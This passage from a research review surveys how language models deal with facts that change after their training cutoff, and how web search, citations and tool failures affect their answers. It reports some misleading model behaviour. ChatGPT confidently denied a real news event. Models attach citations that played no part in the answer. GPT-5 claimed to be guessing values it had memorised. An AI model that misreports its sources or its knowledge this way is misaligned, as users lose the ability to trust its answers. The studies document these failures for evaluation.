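The researchers trained probes to separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't. On new facts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model. Eleven other methods, most of them based on the model's confidence, averaged 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance. Confidence is a poor guide because the model learned the outdated answer in training. In 31% of cases where it recalled an outdated fact, it was more confident than in a typical correct answer. The comparison favours the new probes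 because the other methods weren't trained on examples of changed facts. A standard type of probe trained on such examples reached 0.82.

A model cannot contain news from after its training, so the probes must rely on something that tends to accompany change. Football coaches, for example, lose their jobs more often than companies change owners. The researchers' experiments suggest that the signal reflects how much weight the model gives to other holders of the same post. They also put identical questions to pairs of models with different training cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two dates. The older model had the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of cases. The wording of the questions cannot explain this difference, but the year in each question might, because it was further past the older model's cutoff.

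The models made little use of this signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed it from Llama 2's vectors, none of 300 answers changed. The signal would probably not help with the Riemann hypothesis either, because a probe trained on coaches and governors learns to recognise posts whose holders change often, and a problem that had been open since 1859 gives little sign that its status is about to change.

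### When professional advice changes

The answers to many questions depend on the date, even when the questions don't refer to it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model's answer was based on older and less protective American thresholds. It didn't include the fact that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, or a warning that the model's information might be out of date.

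Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested this more systematically with 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question came from two versions of a medical guideline by the same organisation. The options were the newer recommendation, the older one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". When asked about the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 71% of the time and the older one 15%. Llama 3.1 8B chose them 55% and 25% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. The researchers suggest this is because fewer texts discuss the newer guidelines.

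When asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the newer guidelines. They are poor at reproducing past advice, which matters to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient's treatment ten years ago followed the guidance of the time. This does not mean that they usually give patients outdated advice. Part of the difference may come from guessing, since a model that has learned neither version can still choose the treatment that best fits modern medicine.

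In another test, Guan and colleagues took 55 pairs of old and new recommendations and asked whether each recommendation was in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year for 2 pairs and in a clearly wrong year for 3. For 7 pairs, it accepted the new recommendation in every year, including years before it existed. Its answers for the other 43 followed no consistent pattern. The test is strict, because a consistent pattern required 54 compatible answers per pair, but the results suggest that the model's knowledge of these recommendations is not reliably tied to dates.

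### What models know and what they say they know

An assistant could warn users about old information if it knew where its knowledge ended. People who test a model's forecasts on past events also need to know where its knowledge ends, because a model that already knows the outcome is not forecasting. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models knew with what they claimed to know, using 2,226 American financial facts from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. The models first had to choose the right value from three or four options. In a separate question, they chose a value again and also said whether they knew it or were guessing.

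| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Random guessing would give about 27%, and the accuracy figures exclude numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 therefore knew much more than it claimed. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" the exact figure, $55.51. Qwen3-8B claimed to know most of the facts but did little better than chance.

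Such a denial is not necessarily wrong. Someone who is 60% sure which of four prices is right could reasonably say either "I know" or "I'm guessing", and the test had no option in between. GPT-5 was right far more often when it said it knew, so its claims were informative, but they were still a poor way to identify facts it had not learned.

The researchers also estimated when each model's knowledge and its claims to knowledge ended. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its declared cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to about chance after mid-2021, but its claims to knowledge continued until early 2023. Its score on the news questions last dropped in September 2023, and its declared cutoff is December 2023. A single cutoff date for this model would be misleading for at least one of these subjects.

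Forecasting researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. When Qian and colleagues did this with GPT-5, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model described its answers, and a test that relied on those descriptions would have counted remembered prices as successful forecasts.

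Better instructions can make a model act more consistently as if it had an earlier cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a false cutoff and asked whether certain wars, battles and other events had ever occurred. The cutoff was in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, so the model was supposed to say no. It did so 72% of the time with a plain instruction, and about 90% of the time when it stated its cutoff and then briefly recalled relevant facts with their dates before answering.

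Longer reasoning sometimes made results worse. On questions that did not mention a later event but whose answers depended on one, telling GPT-4o to think step by step reduced its success rate from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brought up facts from after the false cutoff. Even their best instructions leave what a model learned in its weights and only discourage the model from using it.

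### What year is it?

All of a model's training text comes from before its cutoff date, but people may use the model for a year or more afterward. If a model answers in December 2026 as if it were still 2025, it will give the age of someone born in January 2000 as 25 instead of 26.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. The first uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was", and after "In 2045 there" with "will". The first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones is the model's implied current year. In 13 models with only pretraining, it was on average within about ten months of the cutoff.

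The second way is to ask for the year directly. After pretraining alone, two OLMo 2 models gave answers that varied with the prompt, with averages of 2011 and 2016. After training on example answers, both consistently gave 2023, the most common year in those examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the smaller model's answer was 2223. The two measures therefore depend on different parts of training.

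Many developers now include the date in the instructions before each conversation. Researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model to expect this, then tested it with 351 years. The model stated the given year 95% of the time, but the year implied by its other answers matched the given year only 2% of the time. In Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, the figures were 100% and 53%.

These results probably understate how much a date helps in ordinary use, because the test covered every year from 1900 to 2250, while users need a shift of only a year or two. When the given year was 2029, the small model's implied year also moved to 2029, though a single match is weak evidence. But a date doesn't give the model any information about what has happened since training. A model told that it is December 2026 can calculate ages correctly and warn that its information may be old, but it cannot report a proof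 that appeared after its cutoff.

An assistant that lacks recent news can also deny something true. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it a few hours later, the reply began "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake. They must have looked the news up, since no model could have been trained on it so soon.

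A model that relies on its weights can have trouble telling a recent event from a false premise, because neither matches anything in its training text. Training a model to challenge false premises could therefore make it more likely to deny real news, unless it also learns to consider the date. ChatGPT could have said that it had no information about Maduro's capture, but that the capture might have happened after its cutoff.

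### Why developers do not keep updating the weights

One way to keep a model current is to train it on new text every week. Training it again from scratch would be far too expensive, as Cheng and colleagues note. Continuing to train the existing model on recent text costs less but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages older knowledge or skills. Different facts share the same neurons, so a change made for one can affect others. Pęzik and colleagues say major updates are rare because of this risk and because retraining large models is impractical.

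Further training can also change how often a model guesses. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all the questions about events in 2025 and got the 15 it answered wrong. PLLuM, a version of that model with further training, was fully right on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. The researchers attribute those successes to lucky guesses and grading errors. PLLuM evidently guessed more often, but the new training text may not be the cause, because its post-training may also have differed.

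New facts also start at a disadvantage because few texts mention them. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, texts calling it unproved would far outnumber the first reports of the proof.

Another possibility is to edit a single fact in the model, as Meng and colleagues did to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. van Adrichem and colleagues used the same method to change what a small OLMo 2 model states as the current year. The edited model stated the exact target year for all eight years they tried, including 1988 and 2223, but the year implied by its verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2023. When they instead edited the links between years and verb tenses, the implied year moved to within six years of each target, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023.

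The model had only a billion weights, but the result shows that an edit can leave related knowledge unchanged. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". When the proof appeared, their conclusions all became established facts. A developer who edited only the statement that the hypothesis is unproved could easily end up with a model that describes the hypothesis as proved but its consequences as still uncertain.

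### Tests go out of date too

A benchmark has a fixed answer key, which can become outdated just as a model's weights can. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular benchmarks from 2017 to 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers in July 2025. The share of these questions with an outdated key ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. In SelfAware, the key still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong.

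GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. For Llama 2, an older model, the range was 9% to 15%. An old benchmark can therefore make a newer model look less accurate than it is.

The figures for outdated answer keys are approximate because the researchers found the current answers with an automatic search, which was right about 90% of the time in the sample they checked. BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and the old answer may be correct according to that passage even if the world has changed.

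Questions that nobody could answer when a test was published can also become answerable. If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, a benchmark that still listed it as an open problem would mark "it is true" as a hallucination and "nobody knows" as a correct abstention.

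## How does looking things up change the errors?

An assistant that searched the web on 21 November 2026 could find reports that someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis the day before. Search can therefore correct an outdated answer, but it also adds steps, each of which can go wrong. An assistant may find the right page and not open it, or open an old page that repeats what the model learned in training.

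### From the question to a cited answer

In most assistants, the model controls the search. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the software around it runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from this longer text and can answer, open a page or search again.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model treats the fact as one it may lack or hold in an old version | It answers from its weights |
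| Writing the query | It turns the question into search terms | The terms assume the old answer or leave out a detail |
| Ranking | The search engine puts the most useful pages first | The best page is too far down, or missing |
| Reading | The model opens the pages it needs | It relies on short extracts, or overlooks the passage |
| Weighing | It compares the text with other pages and with what its weights suggest | It keeps an outdated answer, or gives up a correct one because of a bad page |
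| Answering | It states the fact with its date and conditions | It drops a condition, or attaches the fact to the wrong person |
| Citing | It links to the page the answer came from | It links to a page that does not support the answer |

One error can involve several of these steps. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. The prompt was dated 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. The model searched only PayPal's own website and included Chriss's name in its query, which favoured pages from his time in charge. It opened none of the 18 results, confirmed the statement and cited an old article on the company's site.

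The old article matched what the model had learned before its cutoff, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. Checking the article's date or running a query such as "PayPal CEO 2026" might have exposed it.

### How much does search help?

The PayPal question comes from a set of 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models in the study. They cover drug labels (62), company finances and share listings (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior executives (13) and the classification of chemicals as causes of cancer (8). Walters and colleagues recorded an old and a current value for each, which let them separate outdated answers from other mistakes.

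Without search, Luna gave 103 definite answers to open questions such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", and 24 of them (23.3%) were right. With OpenAI's live search, it gave 201 definite answers, and 188 (93.5%) were right. Its wrong answers fell from 79 to 13, even though it answered about twice as many questions.

With live search, Luna also judged 97.5% of statements like the one about Chriss correctly, so the PayPal error was unusual. Such errors may be more common in ordinary use, because most of the prompts required a fixed final line that offered "cannot verify" as an option. In a check without search, adding this line lowered the rate at which Luna accepted false statements by 17.5 percentage points.

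Search makes a similar difference to questions about the news. For two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six assistants 150 questions a day based on that day's BBC reports in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a separate test, turning search off lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%.

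Each question had five options, so a model could often pick a plausible one without having read the news. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The lower figure is probably closer to what a user would experience.

To find out where the remaining errors came from, the researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 of them into categories:

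| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| Attached the fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
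| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the smaller shares are uncertain. But the first two categories make up 71.5% of the total, which is strong evidence that these assistants had more trouble finding the right source than understanding it.

A model that finds a related source with different details can give a reasonable answer that still counts as wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a model that was asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. That might have satisfied someone who wanted a rough idea, but it would have misled anyone who wanted the report's figure.

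Such substitutions help explain why every assistant did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. The models write fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. All queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

Legal restrictions also affect which pages an assistant can find. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from collecting its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its replies and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it, although the BBC had supplied every question. Claude must have found most of the same facts elsewhere. An assistant can do that for a major news story, but a local report may have no second source.

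### Snippets and full pages

Search engines usually return a title, an address and a short extract, or snippet, for each page. Luna searched every time it had the live tool, but in 53.6% of cases it answered from the snippets without opening a page. This can be sensible, since the answer is often in the snippet.

To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues then gave seven set-ups the same stored search results for 223 of the facts. Each list had ten results, and one was always a page with the current value. The models could open the pages and search within them. In the table, the accuracy figures cover only plain open questions, and the other two columns cover all types of prompt.

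| Set-up | Right | Opened no page | Cited a page that contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
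| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Luna opened pages far more often with the stored results than with live search, so reliance on snippets depends on the search tool as well as the model.

Across the seven set-ups with stored results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.7% when the model opened a page but did not cite it and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. The gap was widest for athletes' clubs. Among the open models, 20.2% of the snippet-only answers about clubs were outdated, compared with 1 of the 48 that cited an opened page.

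Some of this difference may have other causes. Qwen3-8B was the weakest model and opened the fewest pages, so pooling the results mixes the effect of reading with differences between models. The type of fact matters too. For athletes, the snippets contained the current club in 72% of cases and the old club in 70%, so they often contained both. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new wording only 8% of the time and never the old wording, so a model had good reason to open the label.

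Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied how the models got the page. Walters and colleagues asked three models whether each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs still played for the old one. The models had either no evidence, a list of search results, or the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often they wrongly accepted the old club. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

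| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma made all 14 of its errors with search results when it hadn't opened a page. It made no errors when the page was in the prompt. But this also removed the other results, some of which named the old club, so reading the page may not account for the whole improvement.

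Qwen3-8B accepted the old club as current once without evidence and 16 times with search results. Without evidence, it probably tended to decline to answer or to reject the statement, and the old snippets then gave it a reason to agree.

The position of the question in the context can also matter. A model usually reads the question before the retrieved pages, so thousands of words may separate the question from the answer. The researchers reran 157 cases in which a model had failed to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. The model found the line in 41 of them.

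### When a page and the weights disagree

With the right page in its prompt, Qwen3-8B still accepted the old club 8 times. A model may have learned the old fact from thousands of training texts, and both that training and the current fact in the prompt influence the next token.

Walters and colleagues looked for this competition inside three open models. Each prompt began with a short list of facts about an athlete, one of which gave the old club, and then asked for the current club. A second version of the prompt added the athlete's up-to-date Wikipedia page. The researchers converted the vector at the answer position into token scores after each layer, which gave a running score for each club. By definition, at any layer:

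old club's lead with the page = its lead without the page − (rise in the new club's score + fall in the old club's score)

The new club's score can overtake the old club's only if its rise and the old club's fall together exceed the old club's original lead. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, who moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 in a late layer of Qwen3-8B and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0. This was enough for the model to answer "Barcelona". Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

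The next table gives the average changes over the upper third of each model's layers. The scales differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Switched to new club: new rose by | Old fell by | Kept old club: new rose by | Old fell by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.0 | 21.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

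The page raised the new club's score even when the model still answered with the old one, so the model had not simply ignored the page. In gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, the rise in the new club's score and the fall in the old club's were both about a third as large when the model kept the old club as when it switched. In Gemma, when the model kept the old club, the page still raised the new club's score but hardly lowered the old one's. A second method of reading the vectors gave broadly similar results, although the old club's smaller fall was more prominent in all three models.

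In failed cases, the two smaller models ranked the new club above the old one early in the upper layers, but ranked the old club higher in the last few layers. In Gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

This is evidence that a model can give an old value even after the new one has influenced its computation, but it does not establish why. The prompt presented the old club as a fact, so the page conflicted with that text as well as with the model's weights. The researchers would also have needed to change the vectors to show a cause, but they only read them. In a third to a half of the replies, the tokens they tracked did not include the first one the model wrote, often because the reply began with formatting or a generic word such as "FC".

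Always trusting the document would not solve the problem. In the news study, errors from using a different source outnumbered errors from overriding good evidence by about four to one. Those figures don't measure how often the weights held the right answer, but they show that an assistant can follow a document faithfully and still be wrong. A careful researcher would ask how recent the page is, whether its author was in a position to know, and whether the fact is likely to change. An athlete's club changes often, so a recent page should outweigh anything learned in training. The boiling point of water doesn't change over time, so a page that gives a different value is probably wrong or assumes a different pressure.

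### Did the search find enough?

Some wrong answers happen because the retrieved text does not contain the answer, and others because the model fails to use the text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led study, proposed a way to tell the two apart. The researchers call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer to the question from it.

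Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A text that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because that could be Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so an old article that names Alex Chriss as chief executive would count as sufficient for the question of who runs PayPal. People can therefore apply the test without knowing the right answer, but sufficient text can still mislead.

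People used this definition to label 115 difficult question-text pairs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of their labels. The researchers then used the model to sort three larger sets of questions, some of which required combining several facts. In one of these sets, more than half the questions came with insufficient text.

Adding retrieved text made the models of 2024 more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without the text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and to 66.1% when the text was insufficient. Questions for which retrieval finds too little may also be harder than average, so the added text may not explain the whole increase. Joren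 and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident.

The models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient, so declining all such questions would discard many right answers. Often the missing part was already in the model's weights, or the text narrowed down the possibilities. In one case, the text listed the actresses in a film but not their roles in a television series, which the model could supply from its weights. A better rule combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to release. For the same share of questions answered, this raised the proportion of right answers by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, though on some material it made no difference.

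The newer studies found better results. Luna also answered more questions when it had search, but nearly all the additional answers were right. In the news study, the assistants rarely misread a correct source. Part of the improvement may come from easier tests. Questions in both newer studies mostly needed a single fact that was available somewhere on the web, while Joren's questions often needed several facts and came with incomplete text. Models still sometimes answer wrongly from sufficient text, as the errors about athletes' clubs show, but the stronger models now do so much less often.

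### What a citation shows

A link after a sentence suggests that the assistant read the page and took the sentence from it, but either may be false. Wallat and colleagues, whose 2025 work Walters's group builds on, distinguish a source that supports a claim from one the model used to make it. A model may answer from its weights, then find a page that agrees and attach it. The page supports the claim but played no part in the answer, and the model might have answered the same way if the page had contained something else. Checking for this requires changing the page and seeing whether the answer changes. In such an experiment with one open model, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were attached afterwards.

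It matters if a model answers from its weights and then adds a supporting page, even when the answer is correct. The model will do the same after the fact changes, and may then link to a page that contradicts its answer.

Walters and colleagues measured such contradictions, counting a citation as unfaithful if the cited page gave a different value from the answer. A page that had no influence on the answer but happened to agree with it would pass this test, so their rates, between 1.0% and 9.4% with the stored search results, probably understate how often a page had no influence. A program graded the clear cases, a language model could approve an answer but not fail it, and a person read every citation before counting it as unfaithful.

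When the researchers asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A user who opens the link will therefore often see that an answer is outdated. But the PayPal citation led to an old article that did name Chriss, so it is worth checking the page's date as well as its content.

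How often an assistant cites pages is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the news study, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its replies but ranked fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often, in 84.7% of replies, and ranked third. Six assistants are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

### Audits by researchers and journalists

These experiments use short questions with one correct answer. Questions about public services and the news often need a longer answer, where leaving out a condition can do as much harm as getting a fact wrong.

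*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six assistants on American elections in June 2026, with web search available. The researchers, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked each assistant 20 questions about each of ten states in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 questions were practical, on matters such as registration and postal voting. The researchers wrote reference answers from official sources. A language model then marked possible faults in each reply, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

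In English, 71% of the answers to practical questions were accurate and complete. About 16% were correct but incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models ranged from 61% to 66%. In Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers was lower, at 55%, mostly because the replies left out details.

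The outdated answers show that an assistant can search the web and still give an old rule. Arizona lets voters confirm a signature that officials could not match. For 2026, voters had five calendar days after the election to do this, but every assistant except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday 8 November, and a voter who followed the old rule could have arrived two days late. In Minnesota, assistants often repeated an absentee ballot requirement that the state had changed in 2024. Old official pages can stay online after the law changes, just as old web pages can make a model's effective cutoff earlier than its declared one. The researchers advise election officials to remove or update their outdated pages.

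An assistant could also give a rule correctly in one answer and omit it from another. In Utah, voters have to write four digits from an identity document on a postal ballot, but officials can count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When asked about this rule directly, the assistants mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, they mentioned the digits 9 times and the signature check 4 times. The assistants probably base their search queries on the user's wording, so a broad question may never lead them to the page about the exception.

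The assistants could search, but did not always appear to do so. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. This fits the large drop in accuracy that Suzgun and colleagues saw when they turned search off.

The figures probably overstate the nationwide error rate, because the researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six assistants through the developers' programming interfaces, which can behave differently from the public apps. The remaining questions, five per state, repeated misleading claims about elections. The assistants rejected these claims in 91% of the English answers, but that result had less human review, since a language model graded the replies and people checked only 5% of them.

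For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This is not the share of answers that were false, because the study also counted poor sourcing as a problem. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

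The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants credit their work, which may make them strict about attribution, but they also know the original reports well. Their findings describe the assistants of 2025, which already showed signs of progress. In a comparison using only the BBC's results, the EBU reported that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

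*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a 2026 benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines whether AI models answer consistently from day to day. For ten weeks, the charity's staff put the same questions to leading models every day, and they graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Some also changed their answers from one day to another, so a user who checks once may see an unusually good or bad reply.

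Publishing a correction does not always fix the answer either. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given misinformation about fake images and false claims online, both before and after the charity published its fact checks. Before publication, a model might have had no reliable page to find. Afterwards, it still had to search, find the fact check among the pages that repeated the claim, and give it more weight than them.

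## What do search and other tools do when there is nothing to find, or when they fail?

Walters and colleagues tested search on facts that at least one web page could confirm. People also ask questions that no page can answer, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. A search engine usually returns results anyway, because it ranks pages by how well they match the query, not by whether they answer the question. Tools can also break or return false information.

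### Searching for answers that do not exist

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search. It used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the unanswerable ones with answerable ones of similar wording and length. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" was paired with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" This makes it hard to tell the two groups apart by vocabulary alone, which a simple classifier could do with SelfAware. Each model could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

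With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The table gives percentages without and with search. Its last column comes from the paper's figures for individual models.

| Kind of question | Right, if answerable | Abstained, if unanswerable | Abstained, leaving out Hermes3-3B |
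|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 40.7 → 60.2 | 65.0 → 60.4 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| False premise | 50.8 → 65.3 | 69.6 → 60.7 | 67.8 → 64.1 |
| Missing detail | 73.8 → 80.6 | 27.7 → 22.0 | 27.1 → 23.2 |
| All | 55.5 → 68.8 | 54.7 → 47.7 | 52.7 → 50.2 |

Hermes3-3B, a small model with 3 billion weights, accounts for more than half of the overall drop. The other eight models lost only 2.5 points on average, and none of that loss came from questions to which nobody knows the answer. Search made them slightly worse at noticing false premises and missing details. They were already poor at noticing missing details, and search would not help with that. For example, a search for "capital of Georgia" finds good pages about both Tbilisi and Atlanta, and either one looks like an answer.

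Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make, from 0 to 19. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, while abstention kept falling. To measure what the extra searches cost, they defined

cost of a reply = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

and divided the total cost by the number of correct responses, counting a justified abstention as correct. A reply of 200 tokens that took two searches and 2,000 tokens of reading costs 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. On average, search doubled the cost of a correct response, from 382 to 765. For a version of o4-mini built for long research reports, it was 38,900.

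The paper concludes that more reasoning makes the problem worse, but its evidence is mostly about cost. From low to high reasoning effort, o4-mini's cost per correct response nearly tripled, while its abstention rate fell by only 1.2 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 0.5 points.

### Pages that say nobody knows

People write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows, so a search for a nonexistent answer mostly finds pages about related things. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the pages that six models had retrieved for unanswerable questions. Some pages seemed to support an answer, and others indicated that there was none, for example by expressing uncertainty or contradicting the premise. The mix of pages was closely linked to what the models did:

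| Pages retrieved | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Only pages that seemed to support an answer | 16–20% |
| At least as many of these as of the other kind | 36–57% |
| More pages indicating that there was no answer | 72–84% |
| Only pages indicating that there was no answer | 89–99% |

Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved pages indicated that there was no answer. These figures don't prove that such pages caused the models to abstain. Many pages say that a famous problem is unsolved, but a model will also have learned this from its training text and might have abstained without searching.

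The researchers tested the cause more directly by writing ten such pages for each question and adding them to the searchable collection. Abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suspect the search tool often ranked the new pages too low to reach the models, so the experiment may understate the effect of reading such a page.

Changing the instructions worked better. When the prompt told the models that abstaining was a valid response, abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with a 1.8-point loss in accuracy. Both changes also made the average correct response cheaper.

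Earlier questions in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. An assistant that has just looked up five train times may therefore be more likely to make up an answer to an unanswerable sixth question.

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, improved greatly with search, but on a test in which every question had an answer, so the result shows little about what newer models do when there is nothing to find.

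### When the search results are false

Someone who finds no answer may at least notice the gap. A false answer in the search results is harder to notice. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions, but rewrote the relevant passages before the models saw them. Each question had three false values, which the researchers tried separately. For a question about the German chancellor, they were:

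| False value | Example | Share of answers that repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Misplaced | "11", the answer to another question | 12.6% |
| Impossible | Teslan Fengrave, an invented person | 36.9% |

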